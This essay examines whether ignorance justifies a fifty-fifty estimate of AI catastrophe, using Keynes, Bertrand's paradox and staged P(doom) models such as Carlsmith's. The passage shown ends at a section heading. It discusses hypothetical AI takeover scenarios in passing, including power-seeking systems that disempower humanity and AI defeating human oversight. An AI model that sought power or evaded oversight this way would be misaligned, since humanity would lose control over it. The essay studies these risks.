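# Ignorance priors and the probability of AI catastrophe

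## What is the fifty-fifty argument about AI catastrophe?

The fifty-fifty argument derives a probability of AI catastrophe from ignorance. In its simplest form, the argument is that AI either kills us all or doesn't, and since we cannot tell which, the chance is one half. AI catastrophe here means that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. People who discuss the risk call a person's probability of such an outcome their P(doom), but often don't specify what counts as doom or by when.

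The argument assumes that exactly one of two outcomes will happen and that no evidence favours either. It then applies the general rule that outcomes in this position get equal probability. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, each is one half. The arithmetic is correct, but there is disagreement about whether people really have no evidence about AI, and whether equal probabilities would follow if they had none.

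### The rule and its vocabulary

Probability here means *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. The coin already shows heads or tails, but anyone who hasn't seen it can reasonably have a credence of 1/2 in heads. That is their *prior*, the credence they hold before taking particular evidence into account. If the hand slips and they glimpse part of the coin, that evidence changes their credence.

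Before spreading credence over outcomes, one has to list them. A *partition* divides the possible outcomes into cells, exactly one of which will turn out true, such as heads and tails for the coin or the six faces for a die. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided the cases are equally possible. By "equally possible" he meant that we are equally undecided about them. An even number on a die has three favourable cases out of six, so its probability is 1/2.

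Laplace thought the rule too obvious to need a name. Johannes von Kries later called it the principle of insufficient reason, and the economist John Maynard Keynes renamed it the *principle of indifference* in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Keynes noted that it applies only when we know nothing that would make the probabilities unequal. An *ignorance prior* is a prior meant to express having no relevant evidence. The simplest ignorance prior on a partition of n cells gives each cell a probability of 1/n, and the fifty-fifty argument is the case where n is 2.

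For a die, "six" and "not six" form a valid partition, since exactly one of them will come true, so the 1/n recipe gives a six a probability of 1/2. That is wrong because "not six" covers five faces, each as likely as the six. People can spot the mistake because they know that the faces are alike and that the thrower can't steer the throw. Nobody has a comparable list of equally likely cases for AI, so it is hard to say whether "AI kills us" and "it doesn't" are equally likely, like heads and tails, or not, like six and not six.

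Indifference is less necessary when similar things have happened before. An insurer estimates the chance that a house will burn down from how often comparable houses have burned. Those houses are a *reference class*, a set of past cases in which the frequency of an outcome is used to estimate its chance in a new case. Candidates for AI include animal extinctions and past upheavals such as the industrial revolution. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects them, arguing that extinction from AI is far more unusual than even the collapse of the USSR, which forecasters can at least compare with other political crises. Anyone who agrees may be tempted to fall back on indifference.

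### A joke about a particle collider

The reasoning appeared in comedy before it was used to argue about AI. A reader of the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog recalled the comedian Jimmy Carr saying on the BBC panel show *QI* in January 2009 that everything is 50/50, including the lottery, because you either win it or you don't. The joke is probably older.

Three months later Walter Wagner, a high-school science teacher, made the same argument in earnest. He had gone to a federal court in Honolulu to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, from starting up, because he feared it would destroy the world. On 30 April 2009 *The Daily Show*, an American satirical news programme, broadcast his explanation of the odds, which Schneier (2009) transcribed in *Mathematical Illiteracy*. Wagner reasoned that the disaster would either happen or not, and so "the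 best guess is 1 in 2". The correspondent, John Oliver, replied that he wasn't sure probability worked that way.

The programme contrasted Wagner with the CERN physicist John Ellis, who told Oliver that nobody with expertise in physics saw the slightest danger (Banks, 2009, *The Daily Show does CERN*). At the end of the segment, Oliver and Wagner sit in a bunker, and Oliver proposes that, as the last two people on earth, they should try breeding. He points out that, by Wagner's own logic, there is a 50% chance it will work. According to another of Schneier's readers, Wagner put the chance at zero. He dropped his rule when he knew something about the subject. Ellis's objection about the collider was similar, because Wagner's estimate of one half ignored what physicists knew about it.

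Schneier thought this might be the stupidest risk assessment he had ever seen, but some of his readers disagreed. Several replied that one half is the logical estimate for someone with no information, though one of them added that such an estimate is useless for making decisions. Another reader objected that two possibilities of unknown probability are not the same as two possibilities of equal probability. Unlike Ellis's objection, this one also applies to AI, because it doesn't depend on established physics.

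### Who reasons this way about AI

The best-known statement of the rule in the AI debate comes from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he wrote that people should give a statement a probability of 50% if they are totally uncertain about it. His example was "are bloxors greeblic?" The words are nonsense, so nothing the reader knows can bear on the answer. The argument for 50% in this case is that "bloxors are not greeblic" is exactly as mysterious as "bloxors are greeblic", so both should get the same probability. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, each is one half.

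It is much less clear that "AI will kill everyone" and its denial are alike in this way. Both use ordinary words, and most people know something about how hard it is to kill eight billion people and how machines have behaved so far. Alexander did not treat them as alike. His own estimate in 2023 was 33%, which he presented as the result of a lot of thought. He used the rule to test other people's estimates. Under it, anyone whose estimate differs from 50% cannot claim to be working from uncertainty alone and has to give a specific argument.

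By 2026 Alexander had moved to about 20%, and *My AI Opinions*, also on his blog, gives the reasons. He sees a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity, and says it would be 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives push them. He bases the 50% figure on arguments about how AI systems acquire their values, not on the fifty-fifty argument. He also sees a 30% chance that, if those AIs leave humanity alive, the future goes permanently wrong in some other way, such as through a dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Including those outcomes brings the total to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. His P(doom) could therefore be either 20% or 44%, depending on whether doom includes them.

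A purer case of the fifty-fifty argument appears in the comments on Logan Zoellner's forum post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. Zoellner puts his own P(doom) at 2 to 20%. One commenter replied that there is no reference class, because no species has ever designed something smarter than itself, and so put the base rate "around .5 for sheer lack of evidence either way". The commenter had spent a lot of time on specific scenarios, but the base rate still dominated their overall estimate. They gave a modest probability of doom for the first decade after human-level AI and about one half in the long run, counting permanent dystopias as doom.

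Others start at one half but expect to move away from it quickly. In the 2023 forum discussion *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, one participant agreed that a proposition one knows nothing about gets 50%, but said the probability changes as soon as one looks at the details, and can become quite high if there are many separate routes to disaster and only complicated arguments against it.

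Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, comes close to making the bare fifty-fifty argument. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him giving a P(doom) of 50% and calling it "a coin toss". But he attaches two conditions to the estimate, an undefined period of time and "the approach we are taking right now", and the second is a judgment about how companies build AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, professes about as much ignorance but gives a lower estimate of 10 to 20%. He calls it "just a wild guess", PPC Land reported in *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*, and says most experts would agree only that the chance of a takeover is very likely above 1% and below 99%. Someone who knows only that has no particular reason to choose 50%.

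### The same ignorance, the opposite conclusion

The economist Tyler Cowen also starts from ignorance but ends up far below one half. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argues that nobody could foresee the results of printing or fossil fuels when they were new, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He therefore responds to predictions of a high extinction risk with "radical agnosticism", the view that all specific scenarios, including extinction, are pretty unlikely. He thinks thoughtful people become more pessimistic the longer they reason from a blank slate, because it is easier to describe how things fall apart than how they hold together.

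That explanation would account for some bad arguments for doom, but it can't show that the probability is low. The commenter who favoured .5 made a similar charge against people with lower base rates, accusing them of believing what feels good.

Alexander's essay was a reply to Cowen, and he named it after the mistake he thought Cowen had made. The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy is the move from "we have no idea how this will go" to "it will be fine". Alexander considered three readings of Cowen. Cowen may have meant that very few things have ever threatened to kill humanity, in which case Alexander could offer a base rate that points the other way. Cowen may have meant that extinction is one of a hundred possibilities and so has a 1% chance, which assumes that the hundred are equally likely. Or he may have meant that a danger without proof counts as zero. Alexander compared this last idea to the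 early days of the coronavirus pandemic, when, by his account, doctors found no studies on whether the virus spread between people and took that as reassurance, even though they also had no studies showing that it couldn't.

Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, though he doesn't quite say that it will be fine. He supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it. When people ask whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, he answers that the long period of stability is ending anyway, so staying on the ground is not an option. That addresses what to do, but his essay leaves a gap about what to believe, because every specific scenario can be unlikely while a large share of them end in extinction, and agnosticism about the scenarios doesn't settle how large that share is.

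### No evidence, weak evidence, balanced evidence

Much of this argument would be easier to follow if people kept apart three things they might mean by "we don't know".

They might mean that there is no evidence at all, as with the bloxors. The principle of indifference is designed only for this situation, which is rare when we understand the words in the question.

People who make the fifty-fifty argument might mean that the evidence is weak. But weak evidence moves people only a little from wherever they started, and its weakness is no reason to move towards 50%. In his post, for example, Zoellner starts from 13%, a figure from the prediction market Manifold, and counts all the weak arguments for doom together as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. Odds of 13 to 87 become 26 to 87, or about 23% (he mistakenly writes 30%). Someone who started from 50% and accepted the same bit of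 evidence would go to 67%.

Or they might mean that the evidence is balanced. Considerations that cancel out leave a credence where it was. Alexander describes himself as being in this position in 2026. Most AI alignment specialists are more pessimistic than he is, most other AI experts and ordinary people are more optimistic, and he gives the two groups about equal weight, so he stays at 20%. Balanced evidence yields one half only for someone who was already at one half, or who has counted everything they know, including their starting point, as part of the balance. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses can reach one half in the second way, on the basis of a great deal of evidence.

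The commenter on Zoellner's post confuses weak, balanced evidence with a lack of evidence. The commenter says that the arguments for doom are "incomplete or bad", that the arguments for survival are equally so, and that there is a "sheer lack of evidence either way". The first two claims describe weak and balanced evidence, which would leave any prior roughly unchanged. Only the third could support 0.5 as the prior, and it is hard to reconcile with the other two, since a bad argument may still contain some evidence. Another commenter in the thread told Zoellner that 0.5 would be "a lot more logical" than his 2 to 20% because the evidence against doom is not very good either, but that follows only if 0.5 was the right prior to start from.

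### The dispute of September 2026

These distinctions became a public matter in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that the post had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Axios listed this estimate alongside Hinton's 10 to 20% for extinction, Elon Musk's up to 20%, and the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly". These estimates measure different things, since Hubinger's covers only the next decade and Amodei's includes outcomes well short of extinction.

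Critics objected to the numbers themselves. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argued that no data support them and that a percentage lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. (She also restated Hubinger's decade as "by 2030", which is a much bolder forecast.) Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public takes such numbers as expert estimates, though nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he doesn't know how much to worry.

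Axios offered a more charitable reading, that inside an AI company 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But under Alexander's rule, someone who is completely uncertain should say 50%. Someone who says 10% either has evidence that lowers the estimate or started from a prior other than 50%, and a listener can't tell which from the number alone.

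## Why does the answer change when the outcomes are divided differently?

A person with no evidence about AI could use the principle of indifference to justify a 10% probability of catastrophe, or almost any other number. To get 10%, they would only need to list ten possible futures and make one of them a catastrophe. The principle assigns equal probability to each outcome on the list, but it doesn't specify how to divide the possibilities into outcomes.

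### One event, two probabilities

The fifty-fifty argument divides the future into two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Suppose someone splits "no catastrophe" by whether anyone ever builds AI that outperforms people at everything. There are now three outcomes, which are catastrophe, no catastrophe with such AI, and no catastrophe without it. Exactly one will happen, and a person with no evidence has no reason to favour any of them, so each gets a probability of 1/3. But the same futures count as a catastrophe as before, and one event can't have a probability of both 1/2 and 1/3.

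Let C stand for catastrophe, N for no catastrophe, and N₁ and N₂ for the two parts of N. Indifference over two cells means that P(C) = P(N), and indifference over three cells means that P(C) = P(N₁) = P(N₂). These two conditions can't both hold. Since N₁ and N₂ exclude each other and together make up N, the second condition gives P(N) = P(N₁) + P(N₂) = 2P(C). But the first gives P(N) = P(C), so P(C) = 2P(C), and P(C) must be 0. Then P(N) is also 0, which contradicts the requirement that P(C) and P(N) add up to 1.

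The proof applies to subjects other than AI because, apart from its two uses of indifference, it needs only the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up. This rule is one of the basic axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). The change in a probability when the same outcomes are divided differently is called *partition dependence*. If a list has k kinds of catastrophe and m kinds of survival, indifference gives catastrophe a probability of k/(k + m), so three kinds of catastrophe and one kind of survival make 75%. By choosing k and m, a person can reach any fraction between 0 and 1.

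Keynes described this problem in *A Treatise on Probability*. He imagined someone who has to guess where a man lives but knows nothing about the size or population of any country. The guesser considers the man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. The man is then twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But the guesser knows no more about the British Isles than about France, so those two should also be equally likely.

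Keynes thought that having two parts gives the guesser no reason to expect more people in the British Isles. The number of names someone knows for the parts of a place is not evidence about its population unless they also know how big the parts are. Similarly, a novelist may be able to name fifty ways for humanity to survive AI and an accountant only two, but the longer list is not evidence that humanity is safer. Terrence Fine, a probability theorist quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made the general point that people who are truly ignorant about a set of alternatives are also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions.

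### One in a hundred or seven in eight

People in the AI debate usually list many scenarios to make catastrophe look unlikely. Alexander thought Cowen might be giving extinction a 1% chance because it was one possibility in a hundred. He replied in Astral Codex Ten by applying the same reasoning to a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us or convert us to their religion. They might be long dead, or on their way to Venus. Once the list reaches a hundred possibilities, "the aliens kill all humans" gets a probability of 1%, and adding another hundred can lower it below 0.5%.

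Alexander objected that the items on such a list are neither equally specific nor equally likely. In one of his scenarios, the aliens give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years because their religion requires it. That can't count as one possibility in the same sense as "the aliens want to study us", which covers a huge number of more detailed stories. He is right, so the list doesn't justify the 1%. His objection also weakens the case for one half, because "the aliens don't kill us" covers every peaceful story and is therefore far less specific than "the aliens kill us all".

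Dividing the catastrophe into several outcomes has the opposite effect. If we ask in which decade a catastrophe will happen, and assume for simplicity that none comes before 2030, there are eight possible outcomes, one for each decade from the 2030s to the 2090s and one for "not by 2100". Each gets a probability of 1/8, so the probability of a catastrophe this century is 7/8, or 87.5%. Asking when instead of whether raises the probability from 50% to 87.5% without any new evidence about AI.

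The equal shares also imply that the risk rises with each decade that passes without a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe in the 2030s is 1/8. If that decade passes safely, seven cells remain, and the probability for the 2040s is 1/7. If there has still been no catastrophe by the start of the 2090s, only two cells remain, and the probability for that decade is 1/2, four times what it was for the 2030s. Someone who assigned equal shares to express complete ignorance has therefore made a specific prediction about how the risk will change.

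If the period is divided into single years instead of decades, there are 70 cells for catastrophe and one for survival, so the probability of catastrophe is 70/71, or 98.6%. With months, it is 840/841, or 99.9%.

Always using the finest possible partition doesn't solve this problem, because a finer partition is better only if something makes its cells equally likely. It does work for two tossed coins. They can show no heads, one head or two heads, but these don't each have probability 1/3, because one head can come about in two ways. The four detailed outcomes each have probability 1/4, so one head has probability 1/2. The philosopher John Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that this works because we know that people toss coins fairly and that one toss doesn't affect the other. If the two coins are lying in a collector's display case, the collector probably wants to show both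 sides, so one head is close to certain.

Many partitions can always be made finer. Dividing the time of the catastrophe into months, then days, then seconds moves the probability of catastrophe closer to 1 at each step, while dividing the ways to survive moves it closer to 0.

### Cubes and chords

When a quantity can take any value in a range, there are no smallest cells to count. The usual substitute is a *uniform* prior, which gives equal probability to equal intervals. If we know only that a train will arrive in the next hour, each ten-minute interval gets a probability of 1/6. The probabilities still depend on a choice, but it is now the choice of which quantity to measure rather than which cells to use.

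In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed this with a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of at most 2 cm. If every edge length up to 2 cm is equally likely, the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2. But a cube with a 1 cm edge has faces of 1 square centimetre, and a cube with a 2 cm edge has faces of 4 square centimetres, so if every face area up to 4 square centimetres is equally likely, that probability is 1/4. The same two cubes have volumes of 1 and 8 cubic centimetres, so if every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, it is 1/8.

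The three questions are about the same cubes but get different answers because equal steps in length are unequal steps in volume. The first centimetre of edge accounts for one cubic centimetre and the second for the other seven, so a person who spreads credence evenly over volumes unwittingly favours long edges. A uniform prior on the nth power of the length gives an answer of 1/2ⁿ, and since n can be any positive number, the answer can be anything between 0 and 1.

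The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a family of such paradoxes in 1889. The best known concerns an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. The problem is to find the probability that a randomly drawn chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and let the other end fall anywhere on the circle with equal probability. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if it ends in the arc opposite its starting point. The answer is 1/3.
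- Fix the chord's direction and let its distance from the centre be anything from zero to the full radius with equal probability. A side of the triangle lies exactly half a radius from the centre, and chords nearer the centre are longer. The answer is 1/2.
- Let the chord's midpoint fall anywhere inside the circle with equal probability. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint lands in a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

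Bertrand concluded, in Norton's translation, that none of the answers is wrong and none is correct, because "the question is badly posed". Van Fraassen replied that defending the principle of indifference this way amounts to giving it up, because its purpose was to supply probabilities when the question leaves them open. If someone first has to tell us which quantity to treat as uniform, they have already supplied the probabilities, and we don't need the principle.

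Sassoli de Bianchi reached a similar conclusion in *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), arguing that people can be indifferent only relative to a notion of size they already have, such as length, area or angle. Whether the question can be repaired is still in dispute. Nicholas Shackel argued in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that the only possible strategies are to separate the several questions it contains or to find a reading that makes it a single well-posed question.

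### A uniform prior on the risk of catastrophe

Anyone who expresses ignorance about the *size* of the risk from AI has to make the same choice as in the cube and chord examples. Suppose we want the probability of an AI catastrophe within the next 75 years and have no idea how large the chance is. When people are unsure about a chance, their credence in the event is the average of the chances they consider possible, weighted by how strongly they believe in each. For example, if a coin is equally likely to have a 30% or a 90% chance of landing heads, the credence in heads on the next toss is 60%.

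The simplest choice is a uniform prior on the total chance of catastrophe over the whole 75 years. This treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so the average is 50%, which is the fifty-fifty answer again.

But many people think about risk by the year. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe, h, stays constant, and we spread credence evenly over every value of h from 0 to 1. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − h, so the chance of surviving all 75 is (1 − h)⁷⁵. The average chance of survival is the integral of (1 − h)⁷⁵ from 0 to 1, which is 1/76. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 75/76, or about 98.7%.

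The same result follows without calculus. Pick h at random between 0 and 1, then pick another number the same way for each of the 75 years, and suppose the catastrophe happens in any year whose number is below h. Humanity survives only if h is the smallest of all 76 numbers. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability of survival is 1/76.

The result is so high because yearly risks accumulate. A yearly chance of only 0.92% gives a 50% chance over 75 years. A uniform prior on h puts about 99% of its weight above that level, and half of its weight on yearly chances above 50%, at which humanity would probably not last two years. Few people believe anything like that, but a uniform prior on h implies it. The result also depends on the length of the period. Spreading credence evenly over the chance per 25 years gives 3/4, since 75 years contains three such periods, and spreading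 it evenly over the chance per month gives 900/901.

A third person might not know even the order of magnitude of the total chance, which could be one in a million, one in a thousand or one in two. They could then use a prior that is uniform in the *logarithm* of the chance, which gives equal credence to each factor of ten. There are six such bands from one in a million up to 1, so each gets 1/6. The density of this prior at a chance p is 1/(p × ln 1,000,000), where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying by p leaves a constant, and integrating it from 0.000001 to 1 gives an average chance of 0.999999/13.8155, or about 7.2%.

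Nine-tenths of that 7.2% comes from the top band, the chances between 10% and 100%. The figure also depends on where the range begins. If the smallest chance considered is one in a thousand, the result doubles to about 14.5%. If it is one in a billion, the result falls to 4.8%. The range has to begin somewhere above zero, because there are infinitely many factors of ten between 0 and 1 and they can't all be equally probable. But someone who is ignorant about the risk has no basis for choosing the starting point.

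Using the logarithm involves a further choice, because someone could just as well be unsure of the order of magnitude of the chance of *survival*. The same calculation then gives a 7.2% chance of survival and a 92.8% chance of catastrophe.

| Quantity with the uniform prior | Probability of catastrophe within 75 years |
|---|---|
| Total chance of catastrophe | 50% |
| Constant yearly chance of catastrophe | 98.7% |
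| Logarithm of the total chance of catastrophe, from one in a million to 1 | 7.2% |
| Logarithm of the total chance of survival, from one in a million to 1 | 92.8% |

The problem remains even if the range is narrowed to plausible values. Keynes took an example from von Kries about a substance's volume per unit of mass and its density, which are reciprocals, so a uniform prior on one is not uniform on the other. The yearly rate of AI catastrophe and the average waiting time are related in the same way. Suppose people agreed that the average waiting time is between 10 and 1,000 years. A uniform prior on the waiting time gives a probability of 90/990, or 1/11, that it is under 100 years. A uniform prior on the yearly rate, which runs from 0.001 to 0.1, gives 0.09/0.099, or 10/11.

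### Does the question have only two answers?

A defender of a probability of one half can reply that the question was whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and that it has two answers, yes and no. On this view, dividing the outcomes by decade or by kind of survival answers a different question.

But every proposition has a negation, so it can be posed as a question with two answers. Keynes considered a book whose colour we know nothing about. It is either red or not red, so the probability that it is red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue 1/2 each. The book can't be more than one of these colours, so the three probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 3/2. The forum post *What makes a probability question well defined part II* points out that this reasoning also gives every face of a die a probability of 1/2, for a total of 3. If we ask a separate yes-or-no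 question about whether the catastrophe will come in each of the seven decades, the total is 3.5.

Keynes found another absurd consequence. If "this is red" and "this is a red book" both have a probability of 1/2, then anything red must be a book, since no probability is left for red things of other kinds. Likewise, if "AI kills everyone" and "AI kills everyone with an engineered virus" each get 1/2 because both are yes-or-no questions, then AI can't kill everyone in any other way.

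The defender might apply the rule only to the question somebody asked and fit all other probabilities to the answer. This avoids the contradiction, but the probability of catastrophe then depends on which question is asked first. If the question is about a catastrophe by 2050, the rule gives that a probability of 1/2, and the probability by 2100 must be at least as high. If the question is about a catastrophe by 2100, the probability by 2050 must be lower than 1/2, unless there is no risk between 2050 and 2100. Someone who gives a P(doom) without a date may not know which of these questions they have answered. Keynes remarked of a similar choice, between two ways of counting the possible contents of an urn, that a firm believer in the principle would doubtless adopt whichever "enters his mind first".

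The two-cell rule is no better for naming a definite partition. *Against Self-Location* (2024) discusses a similar defence of a rule about where or who one might be, and argues that specifying a partition is no virtue in a rule unless there is reason to think that partition is uniquely compelling. Phrasing a question with "whether" doesn't provide such a reason.

Alexander gives a better argument for one half in a later post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a process that might be a coin, a die, a roulette wheel or a presidential election. Someone sorts its outcomes into two bins and labels one "heads" and the other "tails", without telling us which is which. The probability of heads is 50%, even though we know almost nothing about the process.

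If two bins are labelled "heads" and "tails" blindly, the probability of heads is 50%, however lopsided the bins are. Suppose one bin has a 99% chance and the other 1%. Each is equally likely to be labelled "heads", so the probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, which is 50%. This reasoning doesn't carry over to "AI destroys humanity" and "AI doesn't destroy humanity", because we can see which label belongs to which outcome. If someone sealed the two sentences in identical envelopes, the probability that the left-hand envelope holds the true one would be 1/2. Once we open the envelope and read the sentence, we need some other reason to stay at 1/2.

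Alexander's bloxors example comes closer to a sealed envelope, because nobody knows what "greeblic" means. Keynes discussed a similar Victorian example, in which the economist William Stanley Jevons gave a probability of 1/2 to the statement that "a Platythliptic Coefficient is positive" because he thought no other value was reasonable. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also have given 1/2 to the statement that such a coefficient is a perfect cube. Readers know that most numbers aren't perfect cubes, even if they don't know what the coefficient is. Keynes also asked whether people who know no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic a probability of 1/2.

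One could rescue the rule by applying it only to sentences in which we understand neither the subject nor the predicate. Keynes considered this and thought it would make the principle useless in practice. Alexander accepts a similar limit for AI. In the later post he says that people object to 50% because they know quite a lot, for example that most technologies don't destroy the world. But the rule fails even for people who know far less than that. Anyone who understands that the first catastrophe can happen in only one decade can see that the 2030s, the 2040s and the 2050s can't each have a probability of 1/2.

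## What happens when the estimate is broken into stages?

Many people who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe list the steps that would lead to one, put a probability on each, and multiply the probabilities.

The multiplication is valid if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps happen. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, or P(A) × P(B | A). If there is a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and an 80% chance that rain would stop a cricket match, the chance that it rains and the rain stops the match is 40%. The 80% is a *conditional probability*, since it applies only if it rains. The probability of a third step must be conditional on the first two, and so on.

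Someone with no idea about any of the steps might give each a probability of one half, applying the principle of indifference at every step. The result then depends on how many steps there are and whether they lead to catastrophe or survival. If catastrophe is *conjunctive*, meaning that it requires every step to happen, then with six steps its probability is (1/2)⁶, which is 1/64 or about 1.6%. If catastrophe is *disjunctive*, meaning that any one failure is enough, then humanity survives only if all six steps go right, so the probability of survival is 1/64 and the probability of catastrophe is 63/64, or about 98.4%.

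Indifference can imply different probabilities of catastrophe even when the list of steps is fixed. Six steps towards catastrophe have seven possible endings, because the chain can break at any of the six or run to the end. If each ending is equally likely, the probability of catastrophe is 1/7, or about 14%. That is about nine times the 1/64 that results from giving each step a probability of 1/2.

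### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The philosophers look a few thousand years ahead and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. They don't count a future in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

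Humanity survives if either premise is false. The philosophers describe two ways for each to fail, and a difficulty for each way:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Recent progress, and the talent and money behind it, suggest otherwise.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. But developers are in a race, and the whole world would have to agree to give up the benefits.
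- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. But they would compete with people for resources, and people would be trying to control them.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity. But every safety measure sometimes fails, and small risks add up over thousands of years.

Only one of these has to work. The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four coins, where humanity survives at the first heads and dies only if all four land tails. P(doom) is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ways of surviving have failed. They calculate it for several imaginary people, who assign the following chances of success to each stage.

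| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **P(doom)** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, because a ninefold difference at each stage compounds four times. Someone who puts each story between 5% and 25% ends up with a P(doom) between 32% and 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues print 24% as the lower figure, which is what five stories would give.)

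They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%, because the difficulties make the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable. They also offer an argument that doesn't need all four numbers. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will hit one of the plateaus still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful systems. To keep P(doom) under 5%, that person has to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would then work. Whether that much confidence is reasonable depends on separate evidence about alignment.

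The moderate optimist's 6.25% is also the answer of someone who knows nothing and assigns one half to each of the four layers. The same person would say 25% if asked only about the two original premises. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that one could add a fifth layer for "other survival stories", and assigning one half to that layer too would lower the figure to 3.1%, below their 5%. In the preprint, they mention several candidates, including rescue by aliens, extraordinary luck, a merger of humans with AI, and hostile AIs that hold one another in check. They mostly treat these as special cases of alignment or oversight. Adding each of the four as a separate layer with a probability of one half would make eight layers and give a P(doom) of 0.4%.

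Dividing their case against oversight into stages raises P(doom) instead, because oversight has to keep working for thousands of years. If we divide that time into twenty centuries and give oversight a one-half chance of working in each, the chance that it works throughout is less than one in a million. If the other three stories each keep a one-half chance, P(doom) rises from 6.25% to 12.5%.

### Six premises and five exits

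The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asks about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans. His six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability after the first assumes the earlier premises:

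1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
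6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives 5.1%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he warned readers not to put too much weight on any of the numbers. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

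Assigning a probability of one half to each of Carlsmith's premises would give 1.6%, but he gives a reason for each of his own probabilities. For example, he leaves a 35% chance that the fourth premise is false because he expects smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reached a lower figure by listing five ways catastrophe could be avoided. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe, a 70% chance that better methods do so if ordinary training fails, a 60% chance that a near-disaster leads people to shut the systems down, and a 20% chance that AI couldn't defeat humanity. Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so he multiplied 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4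 × 0.8 to get 2.6%. He defended the number in a February 2026 debate, Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*.

Assigning a probability of one half to each of the five steps gives a total of 3.1%. Adelstein's probabilities range from 10% to 70%, but the high and low ones nearly offset each other, so his total is about what you would get from the number of steps alone.

### A list of things that must go right

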